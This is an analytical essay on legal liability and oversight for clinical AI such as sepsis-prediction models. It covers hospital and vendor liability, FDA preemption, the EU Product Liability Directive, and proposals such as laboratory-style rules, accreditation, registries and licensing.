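Whether a hospital was careless depends partly on what other hospitals do. Many hospitals with predictive AI do not report monitoring most of their models, and testing every update is presumably even rarer. A hospital that tested nothing could therefore argue that its conduct was normal.

A New Mexico appeals court considered a similar problem in *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about defective jaw implants. It refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a product that the physician had selected, but left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants' safety. It reasoned that such a duty would be unwise if hospitals merely repeated the FDA's work at great expense and with much less data. That is a good argument against making each hospital repeat a premarket study, but it is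 weaker for an update, since the FDA may never have seen the new version's test results.

A hospital cannot avoid all risk by refusing updates, because *Ambrose* was about a failure to install one. Its best protection is probably to run a short test and record the result and who decided to go ahead.

Liability could also discourage monitoring. A hospital that measures a drop in sensitivity and does nothing has created evidence against itself. If courts punish that hospital but excuse one that says it did not know because it never measured, hospitals will have a reason not to monitor. A clear duty to monitor would remove that reason.

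### The claim against the manufacturer

The patient could claim that the manufacturer was negligent, for example because it released the update without testing it properly. She could also claim strict product liability, which would require her to show that the product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Courts have mostly been reluctant to apply product liability to healthcare software, because they see it as a service that advises a physician. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs also struggle to identify a specific defect. Plaintiffs must show more than a software error, and most states require them to prove that a reasonable, safer design existed.

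An update makes that last point easier to prove because the old version is a working alternative design, and an expert can run both versions on the patient's record. If only the old version raises a flag, the patient has much better evidence than most people injured by software. She may also have a claim for inadequate warning if the company did not tell the hospital that sensitivity had fallen.

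Without that comparison, she may be unable to prove causation. Suppose that in a test on 300 sepsis patients, the old version caught 240 and the new one caught 228, and that the old version caught 24 of the 72 patients the new one missed. The chance that the old version would have flagged this patient is then only one in three, well short of "more likely than not". She would also have to show that staff would have acted on the flag and that earlier treatment would have saved her leg. Some states allow a claim for the loss of a chance, which would help her. The comparison requires the old version from the manufacturer and her data from the hospital, so nobody can run it if either has been deleted.

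Strict liability applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change, so a vendor might blame a hospital that had retrained the model on its own patients' data. The vendor might also rely on its licence. In *Sampson*, the court dismissed the negligence claim against the developer because the licence left final decisions to physicians and the developer was not a healthcare provider under state law.

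### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

Preemption is the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. For medical devices, federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court treats many injury claims as such requirements, because a verdict against a company means its design or warnings should have been different.

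In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a pacemaker that had reached the market through 510(k). The court let her claims proceed because 510(k) review establishes only that a device is equivalent to an older one, not that it is safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's coronary artery during surgery. The catheter had gone through full premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews a device's design, labelling and manufacture and finds reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The court blocked the suit because a jury would have been second-guessing the FDA.

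A patient can still sue over a device with full approval if the company broke an FDA requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. Lawyers call this a parallel claim.

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, and Price, Gerke and Cohen knew of only three with full premarket approval. Most manufacturers therefore have no general protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a De Novo authorisation protects a manufacturer.

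Some courts, however, have found the FDA's special controls for a device type specific enough to block claims about the features they cover, as Sreekumar and Horton note in *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare*. A manufacturer of sepsis software, for which the FDA has set such controls, might use them to defend the wording of its label. It would find it hard to argue that they settled the sensitivity of a version the FDA had never seen. The controls might even help the patient, because a company that stopped the measurement they require might face a parallel claim.

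Courts have apparently not decided whether full premarket approval protects a company from lawsuits over updates made under a predetermined change control plan. A company that follows its plan exactly will presumably argue that the FDA approved the method and that the protection covers every version the method produces. If courts accept this argument, patients will be unable to sue over versions that no regulator has tested. If a company departs from its plan, its update may be an unauthorised change, and Sreekumar and Horton think patients can sue over unreviewed changes.

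Preemption does not protect non-device software, because the statute covers only devices. For devices, it affects how much responsibility falls on hospitals. If the FDA put more AI through full premarket approval, patients would get better evidence before sale but would usually lose their claim against the manufacturer, and could sue only the physician and the hospital. That would be a bad trade for patients when a model's faults mostly appear after sale.

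### How much one clinician can catch

Developers' licences and FDA guidance both leave the final judgement to the clinician. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price argues that this requires one person to check for design errors, bias and poor fit with the patient while also treating that patient. According to The Regulatory Review, he cites research in which clinicians often failed to spot flawed or biased models, even with tools meant to explain the output. Many clinicians have had no training in how such models fail, and the information they would need is often missing. For example, the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA authorised between 2012 and 2020.

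Clinicians also have little time to check an AI tool's answers, and the right specialist may be absent. Price told Michigan Law that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's job loses its value if an ophthalmologist must check every answer.

In the FDA's evidence for Bayesian Health's sepsis flag, 48 of the 6,763 encounters without a flag were sepsis cases. A clinician would have to re-examine about 141 unflagged patients to find one missed case, which would take almost 12 hours at five minutes each.

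Clinicians can still catch some errors. Price, Gerke and Cohen give the example of an AI that recommends a high dose of thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient with mild nausea. Any physician should reject that recommendation, but when an AI fails to flag a problem, the physician has nothing to review. Price's evidence is therefore a strong argument against relying on clinicians to notice missing flags, but a weaker one against having them review recommendations.

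He proposes giving clinicians limited, clearly defined roles, supported by training and monitoring. In the longer term, he wants developers to test systems with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of the systems' output. This would show how safe a tool is when nobody catches its mistakes, which is useful to know even if a clinician will always be present.

The American Medical Association (AMA) also wants the law to change. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. The legislation would require AI companies to carry liability insurance, and would make hospitals and vendors responsible for errors when physicians have to use a particular product. The AMA is asking for protection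 for its own members, but Price's evidence supports part of its case. The insurance is essential because otherwise a patient could lose her claim against the physician and the licence could block her claim against the developer.

### Making the hospital liable

Price and Cohen propose broad hospital liability, known as enterprise liability. A hospital would still be liable only if someone had been careless, so it would not have to pay for every case that a properly working model missed. But the patient would have one obvious defendant, and the hospital would have a reason to choose better models and improve its alert settings and its staff's response.

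As an exception, developers that keep necessary information secret would be liable instead of the hospital. In the sepsis case, the hospital would be liable if the vendor had announced the update and supplied performance figures for both versions, but the vendor would be liable if it had replaced the model without notice. This exception would give developers a reason to disclose information that federal rules will soon stop requiring.

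Small hospitals are the hardest problem for this proposal. They see too few sepsis cases to notice a moderate decline in the model's performance. Liability would not change that, though it could make them stop using the model. A fairer rule would treat the information as available only if the hospital could realistically use it, for instance because the vendor supplied results from similar hospitals.

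Even a larger hospital might reject a useful model. Price, Gerke and Cohen imagine 150 injuries, with physicians, hospitals and developers each liable for 50. AI then shifts the physicians' share to the hospital. If it also prevents 60% of injuries, the hospital is liable for 40 of the remaining 60, which is fewer than before. If it prevents only 40%, the hospital is liable for 60 of the remaining 90 and would prefer not to use the AI, even though it spares 60 patients. In this example, the hospital gains only if AI prevents more than half of all injuries.

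Insurance would spread the cost, and insurers might check the quality of AI systems before covering them. But insurers could not learn much from a small hospital's claims. As an invented example, suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a year and a bad update causes it to miss ten more a year. If one missed case in 50 leads to a claim, the update adds one claim every five years. An insurer would do better to base premiums on whether the hospital tests updates and can stop a model.

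**Contracts could undo this arrangement.** A secretive vendor could use an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses, to make the hospital reimburse it for any damages. That would move the liability back to the hospital. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate for the developer to pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital to pay for poor deployment or misuse. They described a buyer's market in 2024, but small hospitals have little bargaining power. The AMA's liability framework of October 2026 also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Price and Cohen's exception would need a law against such clauses to work reliably.

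Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said that health systems are responsible for now.

The last objection is that a developer has less reason to fix its model if hospitals pay for the injuries. Hospitals could demand lower prices or switch to another product, but few can easily leave their health-record vendor. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes enterprise liability for the companies that sell certain AI products, through a federal compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation. The product's price would then include the cost of injuries. This suits faults that affect every customer, but it would give a hospital little reason to make sure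 someone responds to the alerts.

Some developers already accept liability. Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance for its system that detects diabetic eye disease, and Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has it too. Both products do more of the clinical work than a sepsis flag does, so there is less reason to blame a physician.

A workable compromise would be for the hospital to compensate the patient first, then recover the money from the vendor if the fault was in the model or an undisclosed update. The patient would not have to work out what went wrong in the software, and the vendor would still pay for its own mistakes. This would work only if the hospital could get evidence of the fault and its contract with the vendor did not prevent it from recovering the money.

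### The EU's new rules on defective software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers. This settles a question that US courts have left open. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on sale or into service after that date.

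A European patient in the same position would have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. According to a European Parliament summary, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. As with malfunctions under FDA rules, one missed case would not prove a defect, but a measured fall in sensitivity after an update might.

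Manufacturers can normally escape liability if the defect arose after the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence for defects caused by software updates, or by a lack of updates needed for safety, if the updates were within the manufacturer's control. A vendor could therefore be liable for a bad update or for letting a model drift until it became unsafe. If a hospital refuses to install a safety update, the vendor can argue that the missing update was outside its control.

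DataGuidance explains that a substantial change, including one from continuous learning, counts as placing a new product on the market. A hospital that substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. Local retraining could therefore bring a hospital much heavier legal responsibility, as it could under the AI Act.

The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their claims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely to be right. Like Price and Cohen's exception, these rules discourage developers from keeping information secret. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability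 to the patient, according to Product Law Perspective (2026), though it can agree with a hospital on who bears the cost.

Manufacturers still have a potentially important defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Some may try this defence for opaque models, but it would be weak for ordinary drift, which researchers have known about for years.

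The EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover a hospital's negligent use of a product that isn't defective. The European Commission proposed a companion law on fault-based claims for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. If the model issued an alert and nobody on the ward responded, the patient would have to rely on national negligence law.

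## Accreditation, laboratory-style rules and shared monitoring

US hospitals already answer to outside inspectors for laboratory tests, whose results can vary from site to site. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces the rules, which come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Penn LDI describes a December 2024 commentary in npj Digital Medicine in which Daniel Herman, Jenna Reece and Gary Weissman proposed a similar system for clinical AI. Herman directs a hospital laboratory, so he knows CLIA firsthand and may be inclined to favor it. A second group, led by researchers in Utah, North Carolina and Texas, had published much the same idea about a week earlier.

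### One person in charge

CLIA makes a named laboratory director responsible for the results. For laboratories that run the most complex tests, eCFR's *Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* requires the director to ensure that each method is good enough for patient care, that staff verify its accuracy, and that the laboratory corrects and documents any significant deviation. A director can delegate this work but "remains responsible for ensuring that all duties are properly performed". The laboratory may report patients' results "only when the system is functioning properly".

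An AI director with the same duties would help the many hospitals that now spread accountability for AI over several parties. But stopping a model is harder than withholding a doubtful blood result, because a sepsis model may score every patient every 15 minutes without staff releasing each score. The director would therefore need a way to turn the model off. The hospital would usually have no second sepsis model to use in its place, whereas a laboratory with a broken analyser can send its specimens elsewhere.

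One person may direct up to five laboratories and must visit each at least twice a year. Applying the same limit to AI directors would let small hospitals share one. If about 3,500 US hospitals use predictive AI, they would need at least 700 directors. That number is manageable, although few people are trained for the job.

### The rest of the laboratory rules, applied to a sepsis model

| Laboratory rule | Equivalent for a sepsis model | Where the comparison fails |
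|---|---|---|
| Verify a purchased test before use, and do more for one the laboratory has modified or built | A short local test of a vendor's model, and a fuller one after local retraining | Small hospitals see too few cases |
| Run control samples with known values | Score the same stored records every day | Stored records cannot reveal a change in patients |
| Analyse blind samples from an outside body | Score records whose answers only an outside body knows | No standard set of records exists, and experts may disagree about the answers |
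| Submit to regular inspection | Show inspectors the logs, the alarms and what staff did about them | A bad update can arrive the week after a visit |
| Follow lighter rules for simple, low-risk tests | Lighter rules for, say, predicting missed appointments | A generative tool's risk depends on what people ask it |

Daily controls would be easy to run. A locked model must give the same record the same score, so an overnight change means that someone has altered the version, an input or the supporting software. But the control would miss drift, where predictions get worse because the hospital admits different patients or treats them differently. A control with a known glucose level directly tests what a glucose analyser measures, whereas rescoring the same record doesn't test how well a sepsis model predicts what will happen to current patients.

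The main attraction of the laboratory model is its broad coverage. CLIA applies to whoever runs a test, including a laboratory that developed the test itself. A similar rule for AI could cover non-device software and the models that hospitals build. According to Weissman, most academic centres consider hospital-built models exempt from FDA oversight. Herman would also extend duties to companies that host clinical AI, much as CLIA covers commercial laboratories that receive specimens from hospitals. If a vendor ran a sepsis model on its own servers, an inspector could then ask the vendor for the model's test results.

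### Blind samples

An outside programme sends each laboratory samples three times a year, usually five for each substance, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Proficiency Testing Requirements For Clinical Laboratories*. Under the eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, the regular staff must test these samples alongside patients' specimens, using their usual methods, and may not discuss the results with another laboratory before the reporting deadline. A laboratory that deliberately sends the programme's samples to another laboratory for analysis can lose its certificate for at least a year.

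In bacteriology and several other fields, the pass mark is 80%. A laboratory's performance counts as unsuccessful if it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three. The first time this happens, CMS can order training or technical help instead of a penalty, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record, or it has not shown that it is fixing the problem.

The laboratory test would be a bad test of a sepsis model if copied directly. Suppose each round contains the records of five patients with sepsis, and the model must flag at least four. A normally working model with 80% sensitivity would pass a round 74% of the time, and one whose sensitivity had dropped to 70% would pass 53% of the time. The working model would have a 17% chance of failing at least two of three rounds, and the worse model only a 46% chance. Five samples are enough for a laboratory because a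 sound method gets nearly all of them right.

Since records are much easier to copy than blood, the test could be far larger. With 500 sepsis cases and a pass mark of 75%, it would correctly pass or fail either model more than 99% of the time. Physicians would first have to confirm that those patients had sepsis, which would take 125 hours at 15 minutes a record, but they would do it only once. If 100 hospitals shared the cost, each would pay for 75 minutes of physicians' time.

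The test would detect faults in a hospital's data feed, model version or settings, but it would still not measure how well the model predicts sepsis in that hospital's own patients. Hospitals that run the same locked version on the same records should get identical scores, so a different score indicates a fault. The test records would also have to enter the live records system by the same route as real data, and a nurse could be sent to an empty bed to check on an invented patient.

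Someone must also decide which answers count as correct. When a laboratory test has no reference method, the rules allow the programme to use the average result from laboratories with similar equipment. That would not work for AI, because hospitals using the same model would agree even when the model was wrong. Physicians' judgements are a better standard, but one sepsis model's results varied widely depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. Maryland Today's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that there are no standardised tools or datasets for monitoring AI after deployment.

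Laboratories pay for the CLIA system through fees, which CMS raises if they do not cover the programme's costs. Many laboratories use a private accreditor that CMS has approved. CMS inspects a sample of those laboratories itself to see what the accreditor missed. An AI version of CLIA would need a similar check on its inspectors.

Herman and his co-authors do not settle who would fund an AI version, and Penn LDI expects electronic records vendors to object to the burden. ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026) supports building on the laboratory rules and argues that laboratories should have a central role in governing healthcare AI. ADLM represents laboratory professionals, who would gain work and influence. Herman calls CLIA "a time-tested approach". That is true for laboratories, but it does not show that similar rules would prevent harm from AI.

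### A certificate from the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) announced a partnership in June 2025 (Joint Commission, 2025) and published voluntary guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, in September. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

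Under the guidance, each hospital should designate at least one person with relevant technical expertise, "ideally in AI if available", and keep its governing board informed. Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and checked it for bias. A model card is one suggested way to collect the answers, and collecting them matters more now that the federal disclosure requirement is about to end. After launch, staff should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. The guidance does not set a minimum frequency for these checks or a performance level at which a hospital must act, and it does not specify who may switch off a failing tool.

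Hospitals should report safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, with their identity hidden. The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reporting because they think it will avoid a regulatory burden that could stifle innovation. Anonymity probably encourages hospitals to report, but it also makes the reports less useful, because another hospital cannot tell whether the fault occurred somewhere with similar patients or equipment.

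In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certificate based on this work, and it is also voluntary (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). HIT Consultant (2025) had reported that it would be available to more than 22,000 organisations. At launch it focused on hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems, so the number eligible was presumably much smaller (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The fee depends on an organisation's type and size, according to Healthcare Dive.

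Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn the certificate, which it announced on 29 July. The process took three weeks, according to Healthcare Dive, but Hackensack Meridian has 18 hospitals and had already used its own AI governance framework for four years. A small hospital without such a framework would have to build one first, which would account for most of the cost. Three weeks is also too short to find out whether a monitoring process would catch a gradual decline, though it is enough to confirm that the process exists.

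The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certificate covers the organisation and not its AI products. Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reports the health system as saying that every tool "gets traced like a hospital survey". This presumably means reviewing how staff chose, approved and monitored each tool. A hospital could do all of this properly and still use a model as weak as Epic's first sepsis model until its monitoring exposed the weakness.

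Another accreditor, URAC, has separate tracks for AI developers and AI users, according to ADLM. The developer track is useful because a hospital's certificate puts no duty on the vendor. But any private certifier depends on fees from the organisations it judges, and an organisation that fails a voluntary assessment can carry on without the certificate.

### Radiology's registry

The American College of Radiology (ACR) started a voluntary programme called ARCH-AI in 2024. To earn recognition, an imaging department needs an AI governance group, an inventory of its algorithms, and procedures for choosing them, training staff and monitoring performance. The department also takes part in Assess-AI, a national registry. The registry compares the software's findings with the radiologist's report and records details such as scanner type, so a department can compare its results with other departments'.

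Radiology is a good place to start because most of the AI devices on the FDA's list are for imaging. Comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's report also takes little extra work, since radiologists write the reports anyway. But a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may simply accept it, a possibility the FAMOS trial of shared monitoring could not rule out. A registry would be more reliable if it also collected some biopsy results or independent second readings.

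A registry can group hospitals by a possible cause of failure, which a single hospital cannot do. Suppose software detects 80% of cases on most scanners but only 70% on one new model, which 10 of 100 hospitals own. If each hospital sees five relevant cases a month, one alone would need 22 months to detect the decline. Pooling all 100 hospitals would make the decline harder to detect, because overall sensitivity would fall only to 79%. The registry could instead pool the ten hospitals with the new scanner and have enough cases in a little over two months. This works only if hospitals record the scanner model, and testing many possible causes produces false alarms.

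### Laboratories that test for many buyers

An assurance laboratory would test a model once, on records from several health systems, and give the results to every potential buyer. A small hospital could then use independent figures instead of the vendor's brochure. This would also avoid much of the repeated work that Palmieri and colleagues criticise, although each hospital would still have to check its own data feed and how its staff respond to the model.

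Large academic centres and technology companies are best able to run such laboratories because they have the data and the engineers. Many of them also develop AI, invest in it or sell services to its makers. A laboratory with a stake in one sepsis model has a reason to judge competing models harshly, and an established company that helps write the tests can make them easier for its own product to pass. Disclosing these interests would help a little, but barring laboratories from testing products in which they or their owners have an interest would offer stronger protection.

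Vendors that choose and pay the laboratory can also try several and publish only the best result. Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing at any one laboratory, and the results are independent. A vendor that tried five laboratories would have a 41% chance of at least one pass, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. Vendors should therefore have to register each test before it starts and publish the result whatever it is. Buyers could instead pay for the tests jointly, but a hospital that refused to contribute would still benefit if the results were public.

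The other main objection is that a model's performance depends on local context. Michigan and Emory needed very different thresholds for Epic's current sepsis model, so a single recommended setting would have worked badly for at least one of them. A laboratory could reduce this problem by publishing separate results for each hospital that supplied data, with a description of that hospital's patients, equipment and case definition. A buyer could then look for the hospital most like its own, but it still would not know from the results whether its nurses would answer the alerts.

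### ECRI's contract with the FDA

ECRI is a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices and collects reports of safety problems. On 18 November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that it had an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) issued its own announcement on 3 December. The framework is meant to measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them, and ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build it.

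Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that participating hospitals will form an advisory group and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use. According to Yesil, ECRI also plans public dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months begin only after that, the first full results will not appear before spring 2028. Yesil calls the project a nationwide surveillance system, which seems premature while it is still recruiting hospitals.

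The project will be able to detect more if hospitals supply patients' outcomes as well as the software's outputs. The choice of hospitals matters just as much, because those that volunteer are likely to be monitoring their models already, and their results could make AI look safer than it is at an independent rural hospital. The contract covers AI-enabled devices but not non-device software.

ECRI's older reporting network can cover some of that gap. ECRI says the network has taken reports of device problems since 1972, free of charge and in confidence, and now explicitly accepts reports about AI tools as well as AI devices. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, and they can also warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about a hazard.

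ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and records people's impressions, so it does not give an error rate. The high share of unsure answers is more informative, because people in these roles would be expected to know. Respondents most often encountered AI note-writers, which usually fall outside FDA device rules and so probably outside the new contract.

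### Licences for systems that act alone

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose a federal licence for AI that carries out clinical tasks without supervision. Utah is trying something similar on a small scale, under an agreement announced in January 2026 that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The software can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding those for pain and attention deficit disorder, but cannot start new ones. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software can act alone in that class.

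This resembles the supervised period at the start of a doctor's career. If physicians found no serious mistakes among 250 renewals, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.2%. A rate just under that would still mean almost 120 serious mistakes in 10,000 renewals. The reviews are a reasonable way to find common faults, but they cannot rule out rare ones, so someone would have to keep checking a sample of renewals after the software started to act alone.

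A licence also assumes that its holder stays much the same between renewals. This is reasonable for doctors, but a vendor can replace a language model overnight. A licence for software should therefore specify the version it covers, or the changes the vendor may make without a new review, as a predetermined change control plan does for a device.

Doctronic serves patients directly, without a hospital, so the company is both manufacturer and deployer. This makes it easy to tell who is responsible, but no separate organisation sees the patients and can notice a pattern of mistakes. Bergman's proposal would keep a separate organisation involved, because the institution that deploys the system would share responsibility for it. A federal licence would also spare companies from applying to 50 states, each with its own definition of safe.

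### Who sees the data and who can stop a model

| Arrangement | Who sees performance data | Who can stop a model | Who pays | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIA-style rules | Hospital, with external test results going to the regulator | AI director, or the regulator through sanctions | Undecided; laboratories pay fees under CLIA | Government or an approved accreditor |
| Joint Commission certificate | Hospital, and reviewers during certification | Hospital | Hospital | Joint Commission |
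| ACR registry | Imaging department and ACR | Hospital | Participants, mainly | ACR, not a regulator |
| Assurance laboratories | Laboratory and buyers | Nobody, though buyers can refuse the product | Vendors or buyers | Undecided |
| ECRI project | ECRI and participating hospitals, with public dashboards planned | Hospital, or the FDA under its existing powers | FDA, for the contract | ECRI evaluates devices but has no power to enforce |
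| Licence for autonomous AI | Company and licensing body | Licensing body | Developers, under Bergman's proposal | Licensing body |

A hospital can stop a model but sees only its own data, and most of the bodies that would see data from many hospitals cannot stop one themselves. A registry that finds a fault on one type of scanner therefore has to reach someone at each hospital with the authority to act. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions that a hospital should assign in advance: overriding the model immediately, suspending it across a whole unit, and returning it to use. A nurse may need to override the model within minutes, while the decision to return it to use should probably go to someone who has seen evidence that the repair worked.

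Medicare could require hospitals to assign these powers, which a private certifier cannot do. Penn LDI mentions proposals to require local oversight of AI through CMS's existing rules. Hospitals depend on Medicare payments, so they would be far more likely to name an AI director and send basic data to a registry if Medicare made this a condition than if a voluntary certificate required it. The condition would also cover hospitals that are unlikely to join a voluntary programme. Many of these have the least money and staff, so CMS would need to fund a shared director and the registry connection for them before enforcing the rule.
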